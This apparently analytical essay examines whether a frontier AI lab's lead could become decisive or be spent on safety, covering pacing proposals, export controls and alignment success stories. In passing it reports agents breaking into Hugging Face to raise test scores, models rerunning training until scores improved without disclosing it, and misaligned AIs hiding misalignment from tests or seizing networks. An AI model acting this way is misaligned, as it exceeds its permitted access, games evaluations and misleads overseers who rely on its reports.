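| 2 months | 10 months | 3.3 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 4.7 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | 6 months |

A leader that sells its research AI immediately keeps the same gap in capability but loses two-thirds of its lead in time. In Kokotajlo's comparison with cars, this is the wind that pushes everyone forward together. The argument that a lead compounds therefore applies best to a lab that keeps its strongest models internal, as the leading American labs have increasingly done.

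Most followers couldn't afford to use the leader's AI so heavily. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices in October, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. A lab with 300 researchers at the median rate would pay about $260 million a year, more than Z.ai's reported research compute budget of $216 million. Meta or Google could pay that easily, so automated research is more likely to widen the gap between rich and poor labs than the gaps among the rich ones.

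Theft could also undo the advantage quickly. Christiano argues that labs should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, in Patel's summary, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American labs could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50 percent if the labs press ahead as fast as they can. The faster progress becomes, the larger the gap a single theft would close. In the worked example, that gap is 18 months rather than six.

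### How large would the gap have to be?

If progress runs at twice the old pace, a six-month lead equals 12 months of progress at the old pace, and a two-month lead between American labs equals four. These are useful commercial advantages, but the frontier has had gaps this large before without anyone becoming dominant. For example, closed models were about 17 months ahead of open ones in the first of SemiAnalysis's three eras.

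Kokotajlo's military examples suggested that a lead of 30 years would be decisive at the industrial era's rate of progress. If a year of AI progress without any research speedup equaled one year of industrial progress, a leader six months ahead would have to speed up research 60 times to gain an equivalent lead, and a leader two months ahead 180 times. The true requirement is probably lower, because AI improved much faster in 2025 than weapons did in 1900. If a year of AI progress equaled ten years of industrial progress, the multiples would fall to 6 and 18. Nobody has a good way to make this conversion, which is one reason people who agree about the speed of research can still disagree about whether a lead will be decisive.

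### What stopping every rival would take

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a stricter test than Bostrom's. An actor has a decisive advantage only if it can keep developing its technology while stopping everyone else from developing anything stronger, and might plausibly be willing to do so. A weapon that would kill nearly everyone could be decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democracy, which would never use it.

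For an AI company, this would mean finding every serious project in the world, including secret ones. It would have to disable its American competitors and the Chinese labs, keep them from buying or building new chips, and deal with open-weight models that people have already copied to their own machines. It would have to keep doing this for as long as it wanted to stay safe.

A temporary lead in hacking probably wouldn't be decisive. Mythos Preview gave Anthropic the most weapon-like advantage that any lab has publicly had, and the company used it for defense. By Epoch AI's count, 21 large organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, though higher spending may explain part of the increase. The episode shows that a leader who helps others repair their software also makes its own hacking less effective against them. Because Anthropic didn't try to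 stop anyone, we can't tell from this what such a model could do in an attack.

Future systems could do much more. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of badly aligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe, but even if agents could wreck networks, that doesn't mean they could stop every government from training AI on disconnected machines.

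Turning better AI into weapons also takes time. A new weapon may need energy, factories and physical tests, and armed forces then have to learn how to use it. Critics cited in the same essay add that the weapon might not work the first time. A leader whose research is three times as fast can't necessarily build factories three times as fast. All of this has to happen within a lead that is still only six months.

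Some of the possible routes to power that the essay lists, such as cyberweapons and social engineering (manipulating people), need little hardware. The essay distinguishes public capabilities, which can deter others without being used, from covert ones, which work only while they stay secret. States can hold either kind, but a company would generally be limited to covert ones. Christiano thinks that an AI trained entirely inside a data center could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If so, a leader might be able to turn capability into power quickly, but would also find it hard to tell whether the AI was carrying out the leader's plan or its own.

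A leader that found such a route would be under pressure to take it at once. The essay points out that waiting gives rivals time to catch up, and that the leader may not get another chance. This pressure is a problem for success stories in which the leader is careful, because a careful team would want to check its AI before using it for something so dangerous.

### Nuclear retaliation and sabotage

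Nuclear-armed states are hard to dominate because they can retaliate even after a devastating attack. The essay lists the conditions this deterrent depends on, and a decisive advantage would have to remove at least one of them. The attacker could prevent the other side's leaders from ordering retaliation, for instance by killing them. It could destroy the other side's weapons before launch, including missiles on submarines. Or it could make retaliation bearable with missile defenses and shelters.

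Each of these would have to work almost perfectly the first time. If a country launches 200 warheads and the defense stops 99 percent of them, two still arrive. No realistic test could give the attacker much confidence beforehand, and rivals would probably notice a defense or shelter system on that scale being built.

Deterrence protects a state's survival better than it protects its AI projects, though. A government might well not respond with nuclear war if somebody secretly corrupted its training runs. A leader with far better hacking tools could try to hold its rivals back this way without defeating their nuclear forces, but it would have to remain undetected or count on a limited response.

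Rivals can sabotage the leader's AI projects before its lead becomes decisive. This is the central argument of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The paper accepts that AI could in theory give one country a decisive advantage. But it argues that any country that believes this has a strong incentive to attack the leader's projects before that happens, by hacking or physical force, and that those projects are currently easy to sabotage. It calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

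The threat is most credible when rivals can see what the leader is doing, but an acceleration inside a company is hard to see from outside. METR needed 11 weeks of privileged access to estimate a doubling, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. A foreign government might notice an intelligence explosion too late, or mistake an ordinary product launch for one. It would also have to risk war to act on its guess, while the leader could move its work into better-protected data centers.

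The threat of sabotage makes a quiet period of safety work less likely, though a decisive advantage is still possible. Rivals have the strongest reason to attack during the months when a leader is clearly pulling ahead. The leader could reassure them by letting them inspect its work, but that would give up much of the secrecy its advantage depends on.

### The leader's own government

A frontier AI company depends on a state for its power supply, its legal right to operate and its protection from foreign spies. *Situational Awareness*, an influential 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that the American government would eventually take over AI development to some extent and merge the labs' research, much as it did with the atomic bomb. The government hasn't done this, but it has clashed with a leading lab over who decides how the lab's models are used.

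Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

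The Pentagon did not seize Anthropic's models, and the California ruling shows that a company has some legal protection. But the dispute was about two conditions on the use of a commercial product. A lab about to gain power over every other AI project would alarm its government far more, and the government would have a much stronger argument that the lab's control over its models endangers national security.

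Anthropic's leadership doesn't appear to want such power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process most likely to give his company a decisive advantage. A government that took over the project might be less reluctant to seek that power.

If Christiano is right, an AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, and a lab that controlled it might no longer have to obey the government. To stay independent, the lab would have to use the AI against its own government, or at least be prepared to. A careful project could avoid this by working for the government, but officials would then decide how to use the lead, including how much of it to devote to safety.

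## Can a leader spend its lead on caution?

A leader can use its lead for caution only if the labs close behind it slow down too. If all the American labs slowed down together, they could probably delay the frontier by 7 to 14 months before Chinese labs drew level. An American lab that slowed down alone could delay for about two months before losing its lead, because its nearest rivals are other American labs.

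Amodei's September essay is the best-known statement of this limit. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, quotes the central passage, in which Amodei says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

Amodei's proposal followed a summer in which labs had trouble controlling their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to improve their scores. The same month, employees of frontier labs published an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counted over 1,000 signatures a week later, and IFP has since put the number above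 1,300.

When others first called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

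His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
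- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Rival labs welcomed the plan but committed to little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to let in evaluators as well. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. The part OpenAI adopted makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't itself slow development.

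The American and Chinese governments were both hostile to the proposal. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that the United States had to keep its lead and that "whoever wins AI wins." Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook." The Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. China had some reason to read it that way, since Amodei also wanted tighter limits on chips and distillation.

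The White House has since moved some way towards Amodei's first and third steps. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators. Neither government has agreed to slow down.

In the November follow-up, Amodei outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

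### A year at half speed

Suppose the leader halves its pace for a year, starting with a seven-month lead, which is Epoch AI's average for the American lead over China. The table measures progress in months at the leader's normal pace.

| | Independent follower | Follower that owes half its pace to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the start | 7 | 7 |
| Leader's progress during the year | 6 | 6 |
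| Follower's progress during the year | 12 | 9 |
| Gap at the end | 1 | 4 |

The independent follower carries on as before and nearly catches up. The other follower makes six months of progress through its own work, but the progress it gets from the leader, normally the other half, drops from six months to three.

More generally, let the delay D be how much later the leader reaches a given level than it would have at full speed. A year at half speed is a delay of six months. If a share q of the follower's pace comes from the leader, the gap shrinks by (1 − q) × D. A lead of L months therefore lasts until the delay reaches L / (1 − q) months.

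| Lead in months | Longest delay, independent follower | A quarter of the follower's pace from the leader | Half from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 9.3 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| 24 | 24 | 32 | 48 |

The follower has caught up by the end of each delay, so a leader that wants to keep some of its lead has to end the delay sooner.

Two estimates support the view that Chinese labs get about half of their progress from drafting. ChinaTalk expects that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without it, which is about how long a follower seven months behind would take to reach the leader's present level at half speed. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If the Chinese lab still keeps pace, a little under half of its progress must come from somewhere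 other than its own research. Both estimates start from the American compute advantage, so they aren't independent.

The share could also be much lower. If drafting saves Chinese labs only two months, the lowest of the earlier estimates for distillation alone, they would be nine months behind without it. They would then owe about 22 percent of their pace to the leader, and if the leader ran at half speed for a year, the gap would shrink to 2.3 months.

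The example also assumes that the leader's slowdown slows the follower immediately. A real follower has stored data to train on and months of published advances that it hasn't yet reproduced. If that material kept it at full speed for the first six months, it would make 10.5 months of progress in the year, and the gap would shrink to 2.5 months instead of four. A short slowdown therefore loses the leader more of its lead per month than a long one, because it may end before the follower runs out of things to copy.

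The usual figure for China's lag is therefore a poor guide to how much caution the United States can exercise without losing its lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that we should instead ask how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those built on domestic compute, talent and data, and those derived from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research.

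Only part of that second group would shrink if American labs slowed down. Smuggled chips would work just as well, and researchers who return from California would still have the same experience. So q is smaller than the total American contribution to Chinese AI. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation particular attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to prevent.

### Compute limits and release delays

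ChinaTalk's December analysis applies similar reasoning to two policies. Under the first, the government limits the compute that American labs use, or their use of AI to automate research. Under the second, labs keep building at full speed but wait longer to release new models. ChinaTalk concludes that the first would use up a good part of the American lead, but not all of it, and that the second would probably preserve the lead and might widen it. If so, the United States could regulate its labs without waiting for an agreement with China.

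The case for compute limits is that capability rises with each doubling of compute, so labs that give up a large share lose fewer months than one might expect. At IFP's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, American labs would lose 3.25 months if they gave up half their compute and 6.5 months if they gave up three-quarters. A loss of 6.5 months would use up nearly the whole measured lead over an independent follower.

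But the months a lab loses from its lead are the same months it gains for safety, so a limit that hardly affects the lead hardly slows AI down. Parrack's figures imply a more demanding limit. If 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, and a lab would have to give up three-quarters of its research compute to halve its pace. That would delay it by six months in the first year, close to the 6.5 months the same cut would cause at IFP's rate. By the end of the second year, the delay would reach 12 months if the cut permanently halves the speed of research, but would stay at 6.5 if the cut only keeps the lab two doublings behind where it would have been. Nobody has tried such a limit, so it is hard to say which estimate is closer.

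Parrack is more optimistic than one might expect from these figures because he thinks the real American advantage is compute, which a slowdown in research doesn't use up. Labs could move chips from research to safety, security and serving customers. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. That would help considerably in a conflict or in the economy, but would not give anyone extra time to make the next model safe.

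The effect of release delays depends more on drafting, in which Chinese labs learn from American models. If drafting saves Chinese labs about six months and American labs hold their models for six months longer, Chinese labs must wait six months longer for new models to learn from. The gap between the best models on each side may then hardly change. ChinaTalk also argues that the American labs would lose income, but their customers wouldn't necessarily move to Chinese models.

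ChinaTalk acknowledges that delaying release isn't pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. A delay gives software companies time to fix flaws before criminals get a new hacking tool. It does much less to prevent loss of control, since a lab can lose control of a model before releasing it. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test. A lab that holds back its best model can also use it to speed up its own research, so a long delay may make the next dangerous model arrive sooner.

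Some other kinds of caution slow a leader so little that they hardly require a lead. Astral Codex Ten looked at safety laws in California and New York that make large developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic abilities. After asking people at AI labs, the blog estimated the cost at about 1 percent of training costs, with perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands. Together, these would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. The blog equates each factor of ten in compute with one to two years of lead, so the lead would shrink by three to six days. Unrestricted chip sales to China could cut the advantage to about twofold, which at the same rate would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months.

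So concern about China is a weak objection to testing and disclosure, but a much stronger one to the slowdown of a year or more that Amodei wants.

### Widening the lead first

Some people would avoid the conflict by getting further ahead before slowing down. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes a scenario in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. A model that was as big an advance as Mythos Preview would then have no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030. To build this lead, the United States would stop chip smuggling, block Chinese access to foreign data centers, restrict distillation and promote American AI abroad.

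Anthropic argues that a close race makes caution harder, because companies with a rival just behind them feel pressure to release products without proper checks, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expects China to be more willing to talk about safety if the United States is far ahead.

The United States is now trying much of this. On November 19, a Commerce Department rule took effect covering foreign data centers that supply large amounts of advanced compute to companies based in China. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an IFP estimate that such remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and that smuggled chips provide another fifth. Losing both would leave China with about 55 percent of its current AI compute. At 3.25 months per doubling, that loss would add about three months to the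 American lead.

Chinese labs already expect delays. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a report that Z.ai (Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but might now delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot loses all its foreign compute, its major releases could be more than a year apart instead of about six months. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would affect updates to existing models sooner, while the compute rule would hurt the large training runs behind new flagships more.

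The damage may be smaller than these reports suggest. Some operators can keep serving Chinese customers if they get permission by February 17, 2027. Mint mentions that middlemen might lease compute in Japan or Kazakhstan, and that Beijing could let in large stocks of Nvidia's H200 chips from Hong Kong. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have their own stockpiles, so smaller labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai are more exposed. The consultant Paul Triolo expects to learn in 2027 whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

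If the United States blocked all the foreign and smuggled compute and completely stopped distillation, the lead might grow from seven months to 12–17 months. The low end of Anthropic's scenario therefore looks possible, but a 24-month lead would require something more, such as a growing advantage from automated research.

A longer lead would not necessarily allow a longer slowdown. If a follower gets half its pace from the leader, a seven-month lead allows a 14-month delay, the same as a 14-month lead over an independent follower. Stopping distillation lengthens the lead, but the leader's slowdown then no longer slows the follower. Cutting off chips increases both the lead and the slowdown it allows, because it reduces what the follower can do by itself.

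Parrack gives a better reason to secure the lead first. American labs can't rely on their lead while their security is too weak to stop a state. Slowing down would give them time to improve it, so Parrack thinks that securing the lead and slowing down support each other. The order matters less if labs can work on security while they slow down.

### Will any lead feel large enough?

Trying to get further ahead can also make everyone go faster. Amodei concedes a "real tension" in Anthropic's strategy, since a leading company has more influence on others' safety practices but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that racing to lead induces others to race. Export controls avoid part of this problem because they widen the gap by slowing the follower. Widening it by automating research faster would bring on the danger that the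 lead is supposed to give people time to prevent.

People in Washington told Qian that the United States would be more comfortable with pacing AI development if it were further ahead. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian infers from American policy that the answer is "the larger, the better", and expects the demand to get ahead first to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

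According to Qian, this is mainly because people respond to a general fear of China rather than to the measured gap. When tests show China behind, people point to its electricity, data or engineers. Qian thinks these advantages matter little for a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn more power into frontier models. Labs in both countries train on much the same internet text. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

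There is some evidence for Qian's view. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, described the United States as "only six to nine months ahead" and concluded that every month counts. In the worked example, a seven-month lead leaves room for a slowdown, but Sacks treats a lead of about that length as a reason to hurry. Anthropic itself also writes in its paper that the competition has no finish line, which makes it hard to tell when the leader is far enough ahead to relax.

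Still, Qian's prediction is about politics, which can change quickly after an accident. Supporters of widening the lead could answer the objection by naming in advance the lead at which they would slow down. Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months comes closest to such a number, but the paper presents it as a policy goal, with no promise of a slowdown once the United States reaches it.

Even a very long lead may not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. On the figures above, a five-year delay would need a 30-month lead even if half of China's pace depended on American labs. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try hard for an international agreement.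 If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

Lifland and Anthropic disagree about what would persuade China to negotiate. Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States leverage, while Lifland expects restraint to make American intentions credible. China's first reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that it will see a plan combining restraint with tighter controls more as an attempt to win, though neither approach has been fairly tested.

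### Slowing down alone

Everything so far assumes that the American labs slow down together. A lab that slows down alone has to worry first about the other American labs. In the late November ranking that Tom's Hardware reported, models from OpenAI, Google and Meta all came between Anthropic's leading model and the best Chinese one. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* calls the race between OpenAI and Anthropic the most important one because these two companies set the pace for the industry.

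Suppose one of two competing AI companies is two months ahead and halves its pace while the other continues as before. The lead is gone after four months. By then the frontier is two months behind where it would have been, and the other company sets the pace from then on. If the two were level at the start, the slowdown wouldn't delay the frontier. The cautious company's own models might be safer, but the other company would release equally capable models just as soon.

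This is why Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither competed. Embedded evaluators could help labs escape this dilemma, because a lab can make its slowdown depend on its rival's if someone trustworthy can check both. The same reasoning supports Amodei's claim, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that voluntary standards would work better with evaluators in place.

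The evaluators would also need a way to measure the frontier. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Lambert argues that nobody can measure it, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. A law could limit compute or forbid certain uses of AI in research, but labs could keep finding better methods within those limits.

The comparison with a prisoner's dilemma doesn't always hold, because a lab can have selfish reasons to slow down. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and that the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. If a steadier pace avoids such setbacks, it may delay the lab little or not at all overall. This argument can justify enough caution to prevent serious setbacks, but not an extra year or two.

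Amodei hopes that other labs will also copy good practice. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety measures to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the measure. OpenAI's quick promise to accept evaluators fits this account. But accepting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with months of delay, so we can't infer from that promise whether a rival would copy a real slowdown.

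Who sets the pace also matters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. An equal slowdown would tend to keep the companies in the same order, which benefits the leader. Karpf accepts that competition is pushing the industry towards bad outcomes but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to have a government set it, even though that interest doesn't make the rule wrong.

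### What leaders have done

Frontier labs have delayed releases several times, though usually for weeks or a few months. The most prominent case was Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic gave up sales but continued to use and develop its models, so it didn't spend any of its lead in capability.

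The government then made restraint less voluntary. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the White House's response to Mythos as in effect a licensing system for frontier models. A rule that applies to every American lab removes much of the disadvantage a lab would face if it waited alone. It is unclear whether China would do the same. In July, its regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, but ChinaTalk thought it just as plausible that a Chinese lab would publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos.

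OpenAI went further after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman said in an interview that the incident had forced the company to pause training, and that it might have to pace development so that society could prepare. OpenAI paused without an agreement with its rivals, which shows that a lab can stop alone for a while. But it did so after a public failure, and stopping to fix a known fault is easier to defend to investors than stopping to look for unknown ones.

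The labs' formal promises depend more openly on who is ahead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. If OpenAI kept this promise, the other project's most dangerous rival would become its partner, and a short lead would be much more useful. But OpenAI decides whether another project shares its values and is close enough to success, and others could easily disagree with its judgment when the lead changes every few weeks.

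Promises to pause have become weaker. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. A February 2026 revision dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both changes make the promises weakest when competitors are close. They follow from competition, since a lab that stops while others continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer.

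Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The largest delay the company has announced is a postponement of its next training run by at least six weeks.

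## Which success stories fail without the lead, and which survive?

The Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool fail without a large lead, unless takeoff is so fast that a lead of weeks is overwhelming. The Research Assistant survives only if a few months of automated safety research are enough, which looks doubtful. The Corrigible Contender and the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver don't need a lead, but the Contender depends on safety measures barely reducing its competitiveness, and the Improver depends on an agreement that governments haven't reached. Researchers have proposed several plans since Dai drew up that list, and in the most detailed one the leader deliberately gives up its lead.

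The measurements suggest testing each story against a lead of about two months over the nearest American lab and about seven months over China.

### The stories that need a winner

In the Sovereign Singleton story, the lead gives a project time to get its AI's values right before a rival launches something worse. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo said that if people did all the research themselves, even a decade probably wouldn't be enough to align a superintelligence. A two-month lead is less than 2 percent of a decade, and a seven-month lead is about 6 percent. Both are far too short, so it hardly matters whether the project could keep its lead or use it for alignment work.

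The world could still reach a similar ending by a slower route. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a future in which the United States and China hold AI back by agreement until about 2040. They then give the final say over things like nuclear weapons to AIs they have good reason to trust, while people go on deciding ordinary policy. Different countries' AIs would bargain with one another, so no single project would have to win.

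The Pivotal Tool needs less time for safety because its AI has to do only one job. If checking the AI took one month and the act took another, a two-month lead would be just enough. But the leader would have to keep every rival, including nuclear-armed states, from starting again until alignment was solved. A commenter on Dai's list argued that the most realistic pivotal act is whichever one needs the smallest advantage, and that finding it might require an AI with general human-level abilities. If so, the team would have used up part of its lead before learning whether the lead was long enough.

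Governments might achieve the purpose of a pivotal act by consent. If they agreed to stop all new training runs and let inspectors check compliance, rival projects would stop without anyone attacking them.

Defenders of both stories can reply that today's leads are weak evidence about leads during a takeoff. Numbers in *AI 2040*, a policy scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, make this reply quite strong. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives the scenario's timeline for how AI software research speeds up in an unrestrained race.

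| Date in the scenario | Speed of software research, compared with today |
|---|---|
| Early 2030 | 5 times |
| Mid-2030 | 25 times |
| Late 2030 | 250 times, then 2,000 times |
| Early 2031 | 10,000 times |

A leader that reached a 250-fold speedup two months before its rival would gain about 42 years of progress at today's pace. On the stricter reading of Kokotajlo's military examples, a leader two months ahead would need a 180-fold speedup for a decisive advantage, so on this forecast an ordinary lead would be enough.

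Even if AI speeds up progress, the leader would still have only two months by the calendar. The speedup doesn't help the Sovereign Singleton, whose builders need calendar time, unless they let the AI do most of the alignment work. It might help the Pivotal Tool by giving the team an overwhelmingly powerful machine, but the team would have to decide within weeks whether to trust that machine with an attack on every other AI project in the world. The reply also depends on a forecast of the speedup. The best measurement so far is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled.

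### A contender with little to spend on safety

The Corrigible Contender fits today's market better than the other stories do. Several labs are close together at the frontier and sell access to their models, so different users can already have AIs of similar ability. The story doesn't require anyone to have a lead, but the safe AIs have to keep up with the unsafe ones.

Kokotajlo thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence while moving as fast as possible. He compares an aligned AI to a safe car, which has to cost somewhat more than an unsafe one because somebody must pay for the seat belts and airbags.

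Some safety measures could put a lab at a large disadvantage. The AI Futures Project mentions paying for other AIs to monitor a lab's internal ones, and avoiding long chains of reasoning that people can't read. It also imagines companies agreeing to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, a lab that accepted a tenfold loss by itself would lose almost 11 months, enough to put it behind its nearest American rival and the best Chinese labs.

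Competition would therefore tend to eliminate safety measures that put a developer at a serious disadvantage and preserve those that don't. Some of this pressure is already visible, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened their safety promises to allow for what competitors do. These changes are evidence about what labs commit to, but we can't infer from them how much safety a competitive AI will need.

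The story would still work if a method that took little extra effort could align even AIs far beyond human ability. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who has written success stories, judged in 2023 that such a method was possible but probably not coming soon. Without one, the Contender needs rules that impose the same burdens on every competitor.

Even a world of obedient AIs could go wrong. Dai worried that AIs might give people power faster than their moral judgment could develop, or find arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Competition makes this worse, because a user who stops to think may fall behind one who doesn't.

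### What a short lead buys in research

In the Research Assistant story, even a short lead could allow a lot of thinking. If AI researchers think 100 times as fast as people, each gets about 17 years of thinking time in two months and 58 years in seven months.

Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs of this kind could solve alignment in a few years. But that is much longer than two months or even seven, and it assumes that the AIs are already aligned. He gives two reasons why the work can't be rushed. A misaligned AI that understood its situation might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so a team couldn't rely on tests to reveal it. A project might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart a training run with a different design.

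People would also have to check the assistants' work. When Epoch AI had two models do AI research on their own, both repeated training runs until a run scored better by chance, and neither clearly reported doing so.

Hidden faults would delay a project more than open ones. Suppose its assistants completed a third less work on safety tasks than on other tasks. If the project knew this, it could assign them 1.5 times as much safety work to compensate. If it didn't know, and had a two-month lead, it would have to find and redo the poor work and still finish before its rival. Meanwhile, the same assistants would be doing capabilities research at full strength, bringing the dangerous systems closer.

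In this story, the first assumption to fail is probably that the project can use its lead to make its AI safer. Test scores can show that the AI has become more capable, but they can't rule out hidden misalignment, so it is easier to use a lead to improve capability than safety. This conclusion rests mainly on Kokotajlo's argument, because Epoch AI's test didn't involve safety research.

More time and verification could replace a longer lead. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimates that AI companies in an unrestrained race would put about 200 researcher-years into safety, while a verified international slowdown would allow about a million, along with 200,000 times as much compute for safety.

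### An agreement in place of a lead

The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver is the only one of Dai's stories that relies on an agreement between world powers. Its "quality of life" part looks sound. Kokotajlo expects that even if AI stopped improving today, it would transform society over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. The hard part is getting the agreement and making it last.

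*AI 2040* contains the most detailed attempt to imagine one, which it calls Plan A. It presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. Hamamoto describes the main steps.

- In 2029 the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Companies declare their large purchases and sales of AI chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute.
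- All new training stops in the meantime. People can still use existing models, while each country fits the other's data centers with devices that would detect training.
- Training resumes in 2030 under common limits. Companies publish almost all their research, or "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*.
- In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, the countries pause again. They use these AIs to work on alignment, and in 2040 they begin a careful move to superintelligence.

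The plan is meant to remove the lead. Kokotajlo said in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez that he wants other companies and countries to catch up with the frontier, and expects this to happen naturally if research is slow and public. In 2019, by contrast, he argued that a project could win by hoarding its discoveries.

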